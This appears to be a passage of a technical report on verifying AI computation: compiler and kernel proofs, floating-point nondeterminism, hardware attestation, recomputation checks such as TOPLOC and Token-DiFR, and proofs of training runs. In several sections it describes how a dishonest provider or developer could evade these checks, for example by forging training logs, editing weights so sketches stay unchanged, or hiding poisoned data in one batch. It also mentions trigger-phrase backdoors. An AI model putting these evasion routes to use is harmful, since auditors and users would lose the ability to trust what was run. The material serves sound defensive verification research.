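Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, proved 115 of the 175 rules for every rank and size. They showed that if a rule holds up to a certain rank, it holds at every higher rank, so a solver has to check only a few cases. For 110 of the rules, it had to check only one. The solver took less than a second on each of 108 rules and 23 seconds on the slowest. The method can't yet express the 29 rules that involve operations such as reshape, which changes how a tensor's entries map to its dimensions. The proofs apply to the rules as the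 researchers rewrote them in TensorRight's own language, so a mistake in XLA's C++ version of a proved rule could still cause an error.

Splitting the graph among GPUs can introduce further errors. Suppose two GPUs each hold half the columns of the weight matrix W. In the backward pass, each can compute only part of the product GWᵀ, and they have to add the two parts. If the plan leaves out that addition, training continues with wrong values.

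*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks each plan by translation validation. The tool records how to reassemble each tensor in the original graph from its pieces in the distributed graph by copying, joining or adding them. A solver then proves that the reassembled tensors equal the originals for every possible input. Checking a model with hundreds of billions of parameters directly would be infeasible, so the tool divides the graph into stages and shrinks the tensors, sometimes to two entries along a dimension. Lu and colleagues prove that equality at the small size implies equality at full size, essentially because every entry of a tensor follows the same formula.

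The tool took eight hours to check a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours to check one for training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. Both checks ran on a single 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory, which is little computing compared with weeks of training. The tool also caught each of 14 real bugs that the researchers recreated in plans for a smaller model, taking less than a minute for each.

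The guarantee covers only the plan. Lu and colleagues leave out the compilers, the kernel libraries and the software that carries data between chips, partly because these depend on the vendor's opaque code. Both graphs come from the same framework, nnScaler, so if nnScaler misread the developer's script, both could contain the same mistake and still pass the check.

### From tensor operations to loops

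A group at MIT has come closest to a CompCert for tensors. In *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022), an engineer starts with a short mathematical description of a computation and speeds it up by applying rewrites, each of which is a proved theorem. One such theorem justifies swapping two loops. The finished program therefore comes with a proof that it equals the original.

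In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language* (2024), Liu, Bernstein and colleagues then proved that their compiler correctly translates such programs into loops in C. Writing the proof exposed a bug in the version they had already published. If a program built an array of n numbers and dropped the first k, that version produced a loop that ran through all n numbers and stored number i at position i − k, so it wrote the first k to memory before the start of the array. The new version accepts a program only if everything the program drops is padding that the loop never writes.

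The verified code ran about as fast as unverified code in one comparison. In her doctoral thesis, *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026), Amanda Liu tests it against code from Halide, a leading unverified system, for blurring an image. With one method, the verified code took 3.71 milliseconds and Halide's took 3.75. With another, the times were 1.24 and 1.13 milliseconds. The group has since extended the language to sparse tensors, which consist mostly of zeros (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026).

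However, the compiler produces C for ordinary processors, and Liu compiled that C with clang, which is unverified. She also used a "fast-math" setting that lets clang reorder arithmetic. CompCert, a verified compiler, could replace clang, but its proof would not combine with Liu's, because her theorem assumes exact arithmetic and CompCert's accounts for rounding.

### Proofs about GPU kernels

*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) defines a large part of PTX in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It uses this definition to prove that several kernels compute what they should, including versions of matrix multiplication, attention and a small mixture-of-experts layer. AI models helped write the proofs, and the researchers reviewed the definitions and specifications.

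The proofs take 34,034 lines for 454 instructions, about 75 lines per instruction. One matrix multiplication kernel of 98 instructions, which loads data while computing, needed almost 17,000 lines. All the kernels were written by hand to keep them simple, and compilers usually produce PTX that is harder to reason about. The theorems cover only runs that finish, so a proved kernel could still hang.

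An automatic checker can handle more kernels, though with tighter restrictions. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) compares a kernel's PTX with a reference program. It requires fixed tensor shapes and a sequence of steps that doesn't depend on the data. Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 widely used libraries and compilers, the tool verified 105, typically in about 15 seconds each, and flagged 64 as possibly incorrect. The findings led to fixes in CUTLASS, Nvidia's open-source kernel library, and in vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

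Many of the bugs Wu and colleagues look for are timing errors. A GPU's matrix unit works in the background while other threads carry on. If a kernel doesn't wait for the unit to finish, a thread may read the result too early. The kernel still gives the right answer whenever the unit finishes first, so it can pass thousands of tests. Wu and colleagues consider every possible order of events, which lets them find both these errors and waits that a kernel doesn't need. Removing the unneeded waits made some kernels up to 15 per cent faster, which gives companies another reason to use such tools.

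Both projects stop at PTX. Koska and colleagues state that their results assume that ptxas and the hardware are correct. They also assume that the kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, such as reading a number from a misaligned address. This last assumption is hard to prove because the assembler may move later instructions ahead of earlier ones.

One proposal is to prove properties of the finished SASS program. This would remove ptxas from the trusted base, and an attestation could then show that a chip had loaded that exact program. But the proof would require a reliable definition of SASS, and outsiders would have to work out the undocumented parts by experiment.

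### Equal in theory, different on the chip

All these tensor and kernel proofs treat the numbers in a model as real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Chips use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. Because of this rounding, floating-point addition is not associative, so the sum can depend on which numbers the chip adds first.

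The sum of 32-bit floating-point numbers can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. With 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, adding the first two gives 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. If the chip starts with the last two, their exact sum is −99,999,999, but the format can represent only multiples of 8 at that size, so the chip rounds it to −100,000,000. Adding 100,000,000 then gives 0.

Each number in the example layer's output is a sum of 4,096 products. To save time, a GPU splits each sum among threads and combines the partial sums, and different kernels split it differently. A proof can show that two kernels compute the same sum over the real numbers, but the bits they produce can still differ.

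Because cuBLAS chooses a kernel according to the sizes of the matrices, these differences can make a model's answer to one user depend on how many other requests the GPU is handling. Yang and colleagues cite measurements in which a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the number of simultaneous requests and the number and type of GPUs.

Rounding sometimes ruins the result entirely. Language models use a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Subtracting the largest score from all the scores first makes no difference over the real numbers, so a proof over the real numbers holds for both versions. On a chip, the subtraction prevents overflow. Without it, a score of 100 gives e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold, and the program ends up dividing infinity by infinity.

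Working with real numbers still makes sense, because almost every useful way of spreading a training step over many GPUs changes the order of some additions. A checker that required identical bits would reject plans that engineers consider correct. Real arithmetic lets Lu and colleagues distinguish a missing addition from harmless rounding.

Someone who needs identical bits can use a different kind of check. Yang and colleagues represent each output of a kernel as a tree showing which numbers the kernel adds and in what order. Two kernels give the same bits if they have the same trees and round in the same places. The checker compares kernels in PTX and in the equivalent language for AMD's chips, but it too relies on the assembler to keep the order.

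They also worked out the order of additions in cuBLAS by experiment. They then wrote Triton kernels that matched its results bit for bit in all their tests on three types of Nvidia GPU, apart from a bug they found in cuBLAS. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because nobody outside Nvidia can see the code they were matching. DeepSeek avoided the problem for its V4 model by replacing cuBLAS with its own library, as part of making the whole training process reproducible bit for bit.

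### Claims that survive an unverified stack

An operation count measured on the chip doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Nvidia's GPUs contain counters that record how many instructions of various kinds they execute, which engineers use to diagnose slow kernels. If a faulty compiler adds a million multiplications, the counters include them. The limit from the previous section, peak speed multiplied by running time, also holds whatever the software does, as does the limit on memory, because a program can't use more of a chip's memory than the chip has.

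Measurement would be useful even with a perfect compiler, because a theorem like CompCert's guarantees a program's results but not how many operations it takes to produce them. Suppose a matrix has 4,097 rows and the kernel handles rows in blocks of 128. It needs 33 blocks, enough for 4,224 rows, so the chip does about 3 per cent more arithmetic than the graph requires. The output is still correct, but an operation count taken from the graph is too low. A developer who wants to prove a limit on operations from the graph alone has to allow for this overhead or prove a separate bound on the compiled code.

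A counter has its own trusted base, which includes the chip and the software that reads the counter. Nvidia built its counters for engineers who want accurate figures, but a developer trying to hide a training run might tamper with the readings. According to Ansari, the tamper-proof version that a regulator would want still lacks a working prototype.

No counter can confirm a claim about exact outputs. If a compiler error makes a kernel read the wrong row of a matrix, the kernel still does the same number of multiplications and takes about the same time, but its answer is wrong. Proving the exact output from the graph requires every layer down to the chip to be correct, including the order of additions and the rounding after each one. A claim that an output stays within some range depends less on these details if the proof allows for rounding errors, but a wrong row could still push the output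 outside the range.

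## Proving which binary ran and that the weights were unchanged

A proof about a program is useful to an outsider only if the server runs that program. Suppose a company hosts a model and promises to use an approved program and approved weights. Its customers see only the answers, but they can check the promise in two ways. The server's chips can attest to what they loaded, or someone with a copy of the weights can recompute some of the answers and compare them with the server's.

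### From a hash to a signed statement

At two bytes per parameter, the weights fill a 140-gigabyte file. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 32-byte value, called a hash, from this file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same hash, so the hash works as a commitment to the weights. Hashing the file takes a little over a minute at two gigabytes per second. Software can also hash the file in small blocks and then hash the list of block hashes, which lets the server check each block while reading it.

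The server hashes its software in the same way while it starts up, a procedure that engineers call measured boot. A small program built permanently into the chip hashes the next program, usually a bootloader, and records the result before running it. The bootloader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system does the same for the program that serves the model. The hashes go into a hardware register that software cannot overwrite. It can only update the register by a fixed rule:

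```
register = hash(register, hash(next program))
```

A malicious program can't remove its own hash from the record, because the previous program entered it before the malicious one started. Apple devices keep hashes of their startup software in hardware registers and include them in attestations.

The chip then signs the register's contents with a private key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer has certified the matching public key, so a verifier can tell that the signature came from a genuine chip. The signed statement can include a random number the verifier just sent, which rules out replaying an old statement. Finally, the verifier compares the hashes, called measurements, with a published list of approved ones.

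### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a large-scale system that works this way to handle requests that need a larger model than an Apple device can run. Apple publishes the measurements of every production release in a transparency log, a public list from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it. Without this encryption, an operator could show the device an attestation from one server and send the request to another.

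Apple's servers can run only code on a signed list. The chip's security processor loads this list, and nobody can change it while the server is running. The servers also cannot compile new code while running. Model files get the same integrity protection as code. Many other AI services compile kernels while running, so the measurements cover the compiler but not the kernels it produces.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024), outside researchers can download the measured software for each release, check the log for consistency, and run the software on a Mac with demonstration models. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so phones may rely on software that outsiders haven't yet been able to inspect.

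*OpenPcc* (2026) objects that Apple both operates the service and makes the chip on which all the guarantees depend. However, an independent observer monitors Apple as it photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and as it checks the server again at the data centre. According to Apple (2026), Ernst & Young also examined the controls on this provisioning system for the year to April 2026. These checks are useful, but they are audits rather than a proof.

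In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, which brought in other chip makers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that for any component that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. That would make it much harder for a single dishonest chip maker to fake an attestation. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware, and can add entries but not alter old ones. Apple still decides which software its devices accept, so this only partly answers the objection.

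### Attestation on Nvidia hardware

The extended system uses Nvidia's confidential computing, which divides the work between a processor and a GPU. The processor, from Intel or AMD, runs a virtual machine whose memory the cloud company's software can't read, and measures what the virtual machine loads. The GPU uses its own key to sign a separate report on its firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks this report before sending the GPU any weights or prompts over an encrypted link.

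The GPU's report shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running approved firmware, but not which model weights are loaded on it. To identify the weights, the software in the virtual machine has to hash them and add the result to the processor's measurements.

Google's data centres add a third chip, Titan, which protects the startup of the host machine, while Intel's technology isolates the virtual machines and Nvidia's protects data on the GPU (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, 2026). Apple and Google have made the host software open source. A company that designs its own AI chips may still depend on another company's host processors. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) reports that Google's first confidential TPU, its in-house AI chip, uses AMD processors as hosts.

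Attestation can also protect the owner of the weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner from the user and from the company that provides the servers. An owner who doesn't trust the server company can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine with the right attestation.

### What a valid attestation establishes

A valid attestation shows that a chip with a certified key had recorded certain measurements by the time it signed. A verifier can conclude that the server loaded exactly the approved program and weights if several assumptions hold. The chip, its key, and the first program in the chain must be trustworthy, and nobody must be able to find two files with the same hash. Each later program must also hash everything it loads, including the weights, before using it.

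The approved program may still have bugs, and the approved weights may contain a backdoor. Attestation also doesn't cover anything the operator later supplies as ordinary data. A hidden instruction to promote some product would show up in the measurements if it were part of the software image, but not if the operator added it to each prompt.

The program or weights may also change after loading. An attacker who exploits a bug can take over a program in memory, and the register will still contain the hash of the original. Apple offers security researchers separate bounties for a way to run unattested code (up to $100,000) and for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with whatever permissions the attacker wants (up to $1 million). Similarly, checking the weights as the server reads them from storage doesn't detect a later change in memory. The program could hash them again every hour, but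 a compromised program could skip the check or report the old result.

Proving that the code and weights were unchanged requires proving that no input can make the approved program modify them. Nobody has done this for a complete AI server. Smaller components are easier to verify, and in May 2026 Apple published a blueprint for formally verifying corecrypto, its cryptographic library.

Published physical attacks have undermined attestation on current hardware. One of Apple's defences is to hide users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, so an attacker who compromises one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. This does little for a regulator, who may suspect the operator itself, because the operator owns the chips and can work on them undisturbed. Petrie and colleagues propose a design in which opening the enclosure would erase the signing key. Baker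 and colleagues think that security features built into chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other method of verification, but that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

### Recomputing the answers

Recomputation needs no special chips, and it can detect faults that attestation misses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. Attestation would not have revealed the bug if the faulty program was the approved one. The paper also cites tests in which some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

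The verifier feeds a prompt and the provider's answer into its own copy of the model. Because the whole text already exists, the model can process all the tokens at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. The verifier then checks whether the model would have chosen each token, given the ones before it.

Honest servers sometimes return different results because they round differently. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the main cause is variation in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size affects how the server's kernels split their sums. People often attribute the differences to GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order instead. The software developer Simon Willison summarised the finding in 2025.

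The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same score. The rest of the answer can then diverge completely, because the model reads its own earlier output. In one experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and produced 80 different answers. The verifier avoids this problem by feeding the provider's own answer into its model, so that one different choice doesn't change the tokens that follow.

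One solution is to remove the disagreement by using kernels that split each sum in the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such kernels. A server running the same software on the same type of chip should then give identical results every time, so the verifier can look for any difference. In a test from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a job took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels and 42 seconds with kernels of this kind.

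Exact repeatability also lets a customer hire several providers and compare their results. If two disagree, a referee can find the first step where their calculations differ and recompute only that step. Xia and colleagues note that this works if at least one provider is honest.

### Fingerprints of the model's activations

Many providers use different chips and software, so a verifier often has to allow for small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the model's activations (its intermediate results). An ordinary hash would not work here, because one rounding difference would change it completely.

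The provider keeps only the 128 largest numbers, and their positions, from a set of the model's last-layer activations. Large numbers are less sensitive to rounding than small ones, which can cancel to zero on one machine and not on another. The provider then uses whole-number arithmetic to find a polynomial that passes through these 128 points, and sends its coefficients. This takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 bytes for all the last-layer activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in the tests.

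The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the values from the polynomial. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets its rough size, and further digits that add precision. A run fails the test if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much. Across several GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Using a different model caused at least 125 mismatches, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67.

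Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or number format in their main tests, with no false alarms. The overhead was 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider and 81 milliseconds per check. But they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in these experiments, so a perfect score on new hardware is less certain. The margin was also small for 8-bit arithmetic. They expect small changes, such as light fine-tuning or a minor edit to the prompt, to be harder to detect.

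A dishonest provider could also generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the finished text through the declared model once. The activations would be genuine even though the declared model did not generate the text. The provider could still save money, because processing a finished text is faster than generating one.

### Checking the choice of each token

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, checks how the provider chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common sampling program adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier generate their random numbers from the same seed, the numbers are identical, and an honest provider's tokens can differ from the verifier's only because of rounding. In the researchers' tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly.

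When the tokens differ, the verifier measures the gap between their totals. Suppose its totals are 14.20 for "large" and 14.19 for "big". If the provider chose "big", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest servers.

Token-DiFR could almost perfectly distinguish a model with weights compressed to four bits from the full 16-bit version within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's stored record of earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Providers could easily fool an older test, which measures only how probable the answer is under the declared model, by adjusting how randomly they sampled. Token-DiFR still worked when they did this.

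Verification accuracy depends on which differences the verifier accepts from an honest provider. For one Qwen model, pooling results from different GPUs made it hard to detect a small change in the sampling temperature, which controls randomness. Matching the provider's hardware fixed this. One standard software library differed so much from another that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest servers for that model. Both libraries ran the same weights, so a contract that specifies only the weights would leave it unclear whether the provider had complied.

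A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect four-bit weights from two tokens. It doesn't check the sampling, but faking the activations would require running the correct model, which would remove most of the saving from using a cheaper one.

Random checks catch a provider that always cheats more easily than one that cheats occasionally. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of its answers, a verifier needs to sample 299 answers for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from that model. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of answers from the correct model, it would raise about three false alarms in that sample. The verifier would need a test with a lower false-alarm rate, and probably longer answers.

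### Choosing between the two routes

| Method | What a pass shows | Extra work | What the verifier trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The server loaded the approved bits | Very little per answer, but the server needs suitable chips | Chip makers, keys, startup software and physical security |
| Recomputation with deterministic kernels | The sampled answers match the declared model exactly | Slower generation, plus recomputing the sample | Its own computer, software and copy of the weights |
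| TOPLOC | The declared model gives similar activations on the sampled text | About 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token, plus recomputing the sample | The same, plus the choice of thresholds |
| Token-DiFR | The declared model and sampling settings explain the sampled tokens | Nothing extra for the provider beyond sharing seeds, plus recomputing the sample | The same, plus the choice of thresholds |

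If its assumptions hold, attestation is much stronger evidence than recomputation that the weights were unchanged. Someone could fine-tune a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The model's hash would change, but its answers to ordinary prompts might hardly change, so a verifier who doesn't know the phrase would probably miss the tampering. Recomputation also can't show what else a server did, such as whether it kept a copy of the prompts. Attestation can help with that if someone has examined the approved program and found that it doesn't keep copies.

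Recomputation is better for a customer who cares mainly about getting the right answers and doesn't want to rely on the provider's chips. But the verifier needs the weights, so customers can use it only for models with open weights. The verifier also needs the provider's sampling method and seeds. Without the seeds, a customer can still check answers generated with random sampling switched off, but a dishonest provider could run the full model only for those requests.

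When the weights are secret, Baker and colleagues suggest using small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. The developer could commit to its weights with a hash, and the cluster could check the hash and recompute a random sample of answers without revealing the weights to the verifier. The two sides would then have to agree on the security of a few machines instead of every chip in the data centre.

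## Proving that a model came from a declared training run

Attestation and recomputation can show which weights a server used, but not how the developer made them. A developer may claim that a model's weights came only from the declared code, data and starting point. A buyer might want proof of this because undeclared training examples can plant a backdoor, and a scientist might want it because training on the test questions makes a model's score misleadingly high.

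A training run is a chain of steps. At each step the program takes the current weights, θᵢ, and a small batch of data, Bᵢ. It calculates the gradient, the effect of each weight on the average error for the batch, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

```
θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η × gradient(θᵢ, Bᵢ)
```

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Most large runs also keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimiser state, and use them to adjust each step. The developer's claim is true if every step follows the declared rule on declared data and starts from exactly the weights and optimiser state that the previous step produced. A verifier could check this by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computation as the original, and rounding differences between chips would probably change the final weights slightly.

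### Repeating parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* that developers keep a log of each training run, including copies of the weights saved at regular intervals, much like the transcripts in Shavit's inspection plan. A verifier loads one saved copy, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result matches the log to within a threshold that allows for rounding. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates, on the theory that a fake log would contain unusually large jumps. The log was mainly meant to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief would have the final weights but no log. Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computation as training the model.

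Other researchers soon found a way to forge a proof with less computation. A thief can choose a starting point close to the stolen weights and fill the gap with tiny steps, each smaller than the verifier's threshold. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included all seven inventors of the method, showed that a verifier could stop this attack by requiring shorter gaps between saved copies. But the team also found better attacks. For example, because the verifier checks only the largest updates, a forger can make sure that those are honest. The team concluded that proving this kind of scheme secure requires a better understanding of deep learning. In particular, nobody knows whether someone who already has the final weights can find another valid route to them with less computation than training takes.

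*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem than catching a thief who fakes a training log to save computation. A developer who is hiding its data might be willing to use more computation on the fake than on the original run. The simplest fake is to declare that training started at the final weights. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes both the initial weights and the order of the data.

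The verifier then runs a quick test on every segment of the log. Models briefly memorise the examples they have just seen, so their error on those examples falls further than their error on similar examples they haven't seen. If the model trained on the declared data in a segment, this gap should jump at the next saved copy of the weights. The checks can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the original run's computation. Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics, and accept that any check that uses so little computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples. The test also doesn't rule out training on undeclared data, because it only checks whether the model trained on the declared data.

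Newer schemes still repeat parts of the run. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) first measures how much gradients differ between honest runs on different GPUs, then compares gradients instead of weights. In fine-tuning tests, it caught every ordinary shortcut, such as skipping data or calculating at lower precision. The tests also included an attacker who knew the allowed margin and stayed within it. This attacker could not change the model's behaviour as intended, but the same kind of attack beat each of three older schemes, including the two from 2021 and 2023, in at least one setting. The checks add 14.3 per cent to the computation, and their highest rate of wrongly rejecting honest work was 1.1 per cent. However, the scheme accepts small deviations by design and relies on a committee with an honest majority.

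### A zero-knowledge proof of one training step

A zero-knowledge proof needs no threshold because it uses only exact arithmetic. The developer first publishes commitments to the old weights, the batch and the new weights. The developer then proves that applying the training rule to the old weights and the batch gives the new weights.

To check a matrix product Y = XW without redoing the multiplication, the verifier picks random multipliers for the rows and columns of Y and asks for a single weighted total of its entries. If any entry is wrong, this total is almost certainly wrong too. For the layer in the earlier sections, where X has 4,096 columns, the total is a sum of 4,096 products, each with one factor computed from X and one from W.

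A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. It is easiest to see with two products:

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26

The line 3 + 2t equals the first factors, 3 and 5, when t is 0 and 1. The line 2 + 2t equals the second factors, 2 and 4, at the same points. Multiplying the lines gives g(t) = 6 + 10t + 4t². The prover sends g to the verifier, who checks that g(0) + g(1) = 26. The verifier then picks a random t, say 7, and checks that g(7), which is 272, equals the product of the two lines at that point, 17 × 16.

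A prover who claimed the sum was 27 would have to send a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. In a real proof the verifier chooses t from about 2²⁵⁵ values, so a false claim has practically no chance of passing.

With 4,096 products, the prover pairs each product in the first half with one in the second half and sends the sum of all the resulting quadratics. Once the verifier has fixed t, 2,048 products remain, and after 12 rounds only one remains. The verifier then needs just one number calculated from X and one from W. The prover uses its commitments to show that both are correct.

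Some functions in a neural network, such as the exponentials in softmax, are hard to express as additions and multiplications. For these, the prover and verifier agree on a table of every valid input-output pair, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. A 16-bit input requires a table with 65,536 rows.

The prover handles the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update in this way. Each training step must then start from the weights that the previous step's proof committed to. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) folds the separate proofs into a single certificate. Folding generally works by proving that the certificate so far is valid and that the next step is correct, so the certificate doesn't have to grow with the length of the run. The paper reports a final certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes that takes less than a fifth of a second to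 check.

An unbroken chain of such proofs would establish nearly the whole claim, including "from nothing else", because it leaves no step at which undeclared data could affect the weights. The verifier would still have to examine the starting weights and the code, since either could contain the results of earlier training. The proof applies to a run in whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so the developer would also have to release the weights from that run rather than from an ordinary floating-point run.

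### What the proofs would cost

The best published figures are for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. They include the earlier figure of 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues ran the same software and measured higher ratios. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a proof took 38 seconds with 64-token inputs, or 5,000 times as long as the step without a proof. With 2,048-token inputs, it took 253 seconds, or 11,100 times as long.

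A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for several months, going by Baker and colleagues' description of large-scale computing. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips for three months. If proving takes a thousand times as long as training, the same chips would need 250 years to prove the run. The developer could prove many steps at once, but finishing in three months would take ten million chips. At the highest ratio of proving time to training time that Xia and colleagues measured, the original 10,000 chips would need nearly 2,800 years.

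Even these figures may be too low, because training a model from scratch changes every weight at every step, and the prover would need a new commitment to the weights each time. In low-rank fine-tuning the original weights never change, so the prover can commit to them once, which takes 156 to 554 seconds, and reuse the commitment at every step. Proving one step of fine-tuning for a 7-billion-parameter model also takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

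A developer can reduce the computation needed for proofs by committing to every step during training and proving only a random sample afterwards. Suppose a run has a million steps and the verifier picks 100 of them. If proving a step takes a thousand times the computation of running it, the proofs would add 10 per cent to the run's computation. If 3 per cent of the steps were false, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. But if only 1,000 steps were false, the sample would miss them all about nine times out of ten. The commitments also take resources. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later recomputes a sample of them on trusted hardware, without zero-knowledge proofs. It slowed training by 11 to 36 per cent, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training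 samples.

Another way to save computation is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The paper's estimate of about two minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model is the sum of times for separate operations on synthetic numbers. However, a stolen copy of the model would reach the same score, so this proof can't show which training run produced the weights.

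### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a signed record of every step with random replay. They wanted other scientists to be able to check how a model was trained without training it again. A recording program runs beside the training program and does the following at each step:

```
1. Sketch the weights and optimiser state, and hash the batch.
2. Let the training program take its step.
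3. Sketch the new weights and optimiser state.
4. Draw a random number from a keyed hash of the record so far.
5. If the number is below 0.01, repeat the declared step and compare.
6. Sign the record, including a hash of the previous record.
```

The developer has to submit the result of each step before learning whether the program will repeat that step. Each signing key works only once, and every record contains a hash of the previous record, so editing an old record would break the chain of hashes.

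A sketch is a fingerprint of the weights. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the result. This is fast enough to do at every step, and a verifier can later calculate the same sketch from the released weights.

Some changes to the weights leave the sketch the same because their effects cancel out in every column. Liu and Sharma prove that any such change must alter at least l + 1 weights in some row, where l is the number of columns in the random matrix. For example, if each row has 4,096 weights and the random matrix has 41 columns, changing a row without changing the sketch requires altering at least 42 of its weights.

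The record also has to rule out other ways of using undeclared data. A developer could hide a dataset inside the training code, so the system seals the compiled code for the training step and limits its size. The verifier also receives the starting weights, because the developer could have trained them on undeclared data.

The program stores a hash of every fixed-length passage so that people can search the data. To check whether the model trained on a particular passage, a verifier calculates the passage's hash and looks for it in the record. If the hash is missing from a valid record, the passage was not in the declared data. Changing one word would produce a different hash, so the search finds only exact matches.

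Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models. At 2 billion parameters, with 1 per cent of the steps repeated, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. That is far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof of every step would add. Checking the finished record takes only one processor core and a fixed amount of memory, however long the record is.

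### What random replay can catch

Under the soundness theorem for *Training Witnesses*, the verifier accepts a record containing at least k false steps with probability at most εᵏ, where ε is the highest probability that any one false step escapes detection.

Usually ε depends on the replay rate. If the program repeats a fraction p of the steps and a false step leaves the wrong optimiser state, the probability that the step goes undetected is at most 1 − p. At a replay rate of 1 per cent, the probability that 300 false steps all go undetected is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten false steps would all go undetected about 90 per cent of the time, and a single false step 99 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a single false step, the program would have to repeat 95 per cent of the run.

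Some kinds of cheating need very few training steps. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread undeclared data evenly through the run and detected harmful amounts almost every time, but a developer could put all of it into one batch. Liu and Sharma cite research finding that the number of poisoned examples needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as the model grows. One batch in a large run can hold thousands of examples. The effect of a single batch might fade during later training, but random replay would probably miss the batch.

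The theorem also gives a much weaker guarantee if the developer edits the weights directly. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimiser state, which includes an average of recent gradients, so a replay would expose the extra training. A direct edit can leave the optimiser state correct, and a developer who knows the random matrix can design the edit to leave the sketch unchanged. Even if the program repeats the step where the edit was made, it can then detect the edit only by comparing one randomly chosen weight with its correct value.

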